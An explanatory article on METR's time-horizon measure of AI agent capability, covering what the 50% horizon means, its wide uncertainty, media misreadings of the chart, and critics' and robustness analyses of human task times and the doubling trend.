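METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, so even "about five hours" suggests more precision than METR has.

The five hours refer to how long the tasks take humans. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so Opus 4.5 might finish a five-hour task in one hour. Neither finishing that quickly nor running all night without solving anything would change its horizon.

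A manager also can't safely hand Opus 4.5 just any five-hour task. The fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success at that length, but the chance varies from task to task. METR illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The manager can't tell from the horizon alone which group a new task is in.

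The horizon is much shorter when models must succeed reliably. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which models succeed in all of four attempts half the time. Averaged over models, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, which for Opus 4.5 would mean about two hours. Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more.

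These figures also come from software and similar work. On tasks that require looking at a computer screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would be three to seven minutes instead of 4 hours 49 minutes.

An AI would have to do still more to replace a worker. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so METR compares them to work a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project. Someone who already knows the code might finish a five-hour task in far less time. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon would not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complex ways that take more work to fix.

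### What Kwa still defends

Kwa stands by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubled every six to seven months, and thinks it matters much more than any one model's horizon. He also defends the measure as an intuitive way to compare AI with people on software and research tasks.

The trend can be reliable even if the individual horizon estimates are imprecise, because the estimates are so far apart. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. Suppose horizons rose across that whole range and METR overestimated the last one by a factor of two. The true rise would then be about 12 doublings instead of 13 in the same period, so the doubling time would be off by only about 8%. For the same reason, Kwa isn't troubled by whether GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds.

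This argument is weaker for short periods. Kwa passes on a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times. If METR consistently misjudged their length, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

Kwa also defended the paper's extrapolation that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. That date now looks late, because Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. Going from 40 hours to 167 requires two doublings, which would take about 13 months at the old rate and seven at the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal gives. A month-long horizon still wouldn't mean that AI can do a month of anyone's job, because, as Kwa warns, METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas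 most human work of that length requires collaboration.

### What readers did with the warnings

Far more people have seen METR's time-horizon chart than will read a note on its method. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. They also think it helped inspire calls to slow AI development, including calls from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

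People complained early on that readers were overlooking the limits. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, agreed that the paper doesn't claim to cover tasks in general, but objected that social media posts made that "unwarranted leap". None of the posts he had seen mentioned that a graph about software might not apply to the rest of cognition. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes the same leap, and notes that posts sharing the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* corrects people who thought the paper predicted that within five years AI could do whatever a remote worker does in a month, when the prediction was about software tasks.

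In February 2026, MIT Technology Review ran an article by Grace Huckins that called METR's time-horizon chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. In the article, Kwa predicted that others would strip out METR's caveats.

A news report from the same month fits Kwa's prediction. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) correctly describes the chart as a measure of software development, but then says AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The chart shows a doubling in the length of tasks that agents complete half the time. An agent whose horizon goes from two hours to four isn't twice as good at two-hour tasks, because it already succeeded at half of them and doubling that rate would mean never failing.

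Coverage of the November update was mixed. Faisal's headline says that AI finishes a week's worth of human work but "still fails the judgment test", and it doesn't mention software or the 50% success rate. Newsroom America's headline is better because it limits the gains to verifiable tasks. Its article also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Faisal's summary states that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Both reports give the original chart a doubling time of about four months, although Kwa's long-run figure was six to seven. The writers may have meant a faster recent trend, but the slope is the result Kwa most wanted people to get right.

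Several journalists explained the limits. Derek Thompson spoke to METR employees, read their explanations and wrote a list of myths about the chart. He also quoted Sydney Von Arx of METR, who had told Huckins that people were reading too much into the chart in "a bunch of ways". Lee (2026) warned in the subtitle of *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart "might be obsolete soon".

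*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper, may be the most careful reading of METR's results. It explains that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended, and it leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, as METR's label suggests. But it then extends the trend to 2,000 hours, a working year. It calls the resulting dates an extrapolation, not a forecast, though Kwa had already described speculation about horizons of months or years as "fraught". An agent with a three-year horizon might do as well as an employee whose manager gives regular feedback, or it might need no feedback at all. METR's tasks can't distinguish these possibilities because none of them involves going back and forth with a person.

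### What the critics add

Some critics think the problem lies in METR's data rather than in how people read it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks, and argues against drawing large conclusions about timelines or individual models from so few. Kwa conceded that the lack of long tasks was becoming a problem, and METR soon enlarged the suite from about 170 tasks to 228. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), new estimates for 14 models generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals, but those intervals are so wide that this is a lenient test.

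Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons with work inside AI companies. He finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons are converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and were not measured by METR. Naam's results support METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than real work. They are evidence against applying the chart to everyday research, which METR had advised against, although his title blames the charts themselves.

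The human times are a harder problem for METR, because errors in them affect the horizons even on METR's own tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate. For the rest, it averages the times of successful attempts by contractors with about five years of relevant experience. METR discloses most of this. Kwa acknowledges that top engineers would be faster, and explains that METR ignores failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. He thinks other reasonable conventions could change the horizons by more than a quarter.

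### Which warnings hold up?

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* tested how much the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the individual horizons changed far more. METR's March note had also found large effects on individual horizons.

| Change to the analysis | Who tried it | Effect on 50% time horizons |
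|---|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in the human times | ErnestScribbler | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take failed human attempts into account | ErnestScribbler | 28–47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | ErnestScribbler | Up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Fit other reasonable curves | METR | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Use only the private tasks | METR | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, generally within 5–10% for others |
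| Correct for noise in the human times | METR | Perhaps 30% shorter for the best models, with 0–60% possible |

An error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 raises the whole trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. But 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the long-run rate the error shifts the date of any milestone by roughly eight months. Dates projected from the trend can therefore be wrong even if the doubling time is right.

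METR also found that better performance can produce a shorter horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to nine hours. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then drops to 50% success at a longer task length. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

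Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either, but they found a problem missing from METR's lists: tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off in the same way among longer tasks. Their better-fitting model mostly changes the estimates for older AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's confidence intervals. METR could usefully add that equal steps on the chart need not be equal gains in ability.

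Zhao proves that METR's type of curve can't rule out a risk of failure that rises as a task goes on. Zhao therefore rejects the conclusion, which several analysts have drawn from the curve, that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. METR's answers don't cover this inference either. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It completes 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks, so the second hour looks much safer than the first, even though the risk is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task give more information than the curve. In METR's older data, they suggest a rising risk for five leading models. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

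The doubling time would also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors tended to get the harder tasks, because the recorded human times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for the records that would show whether it happened.
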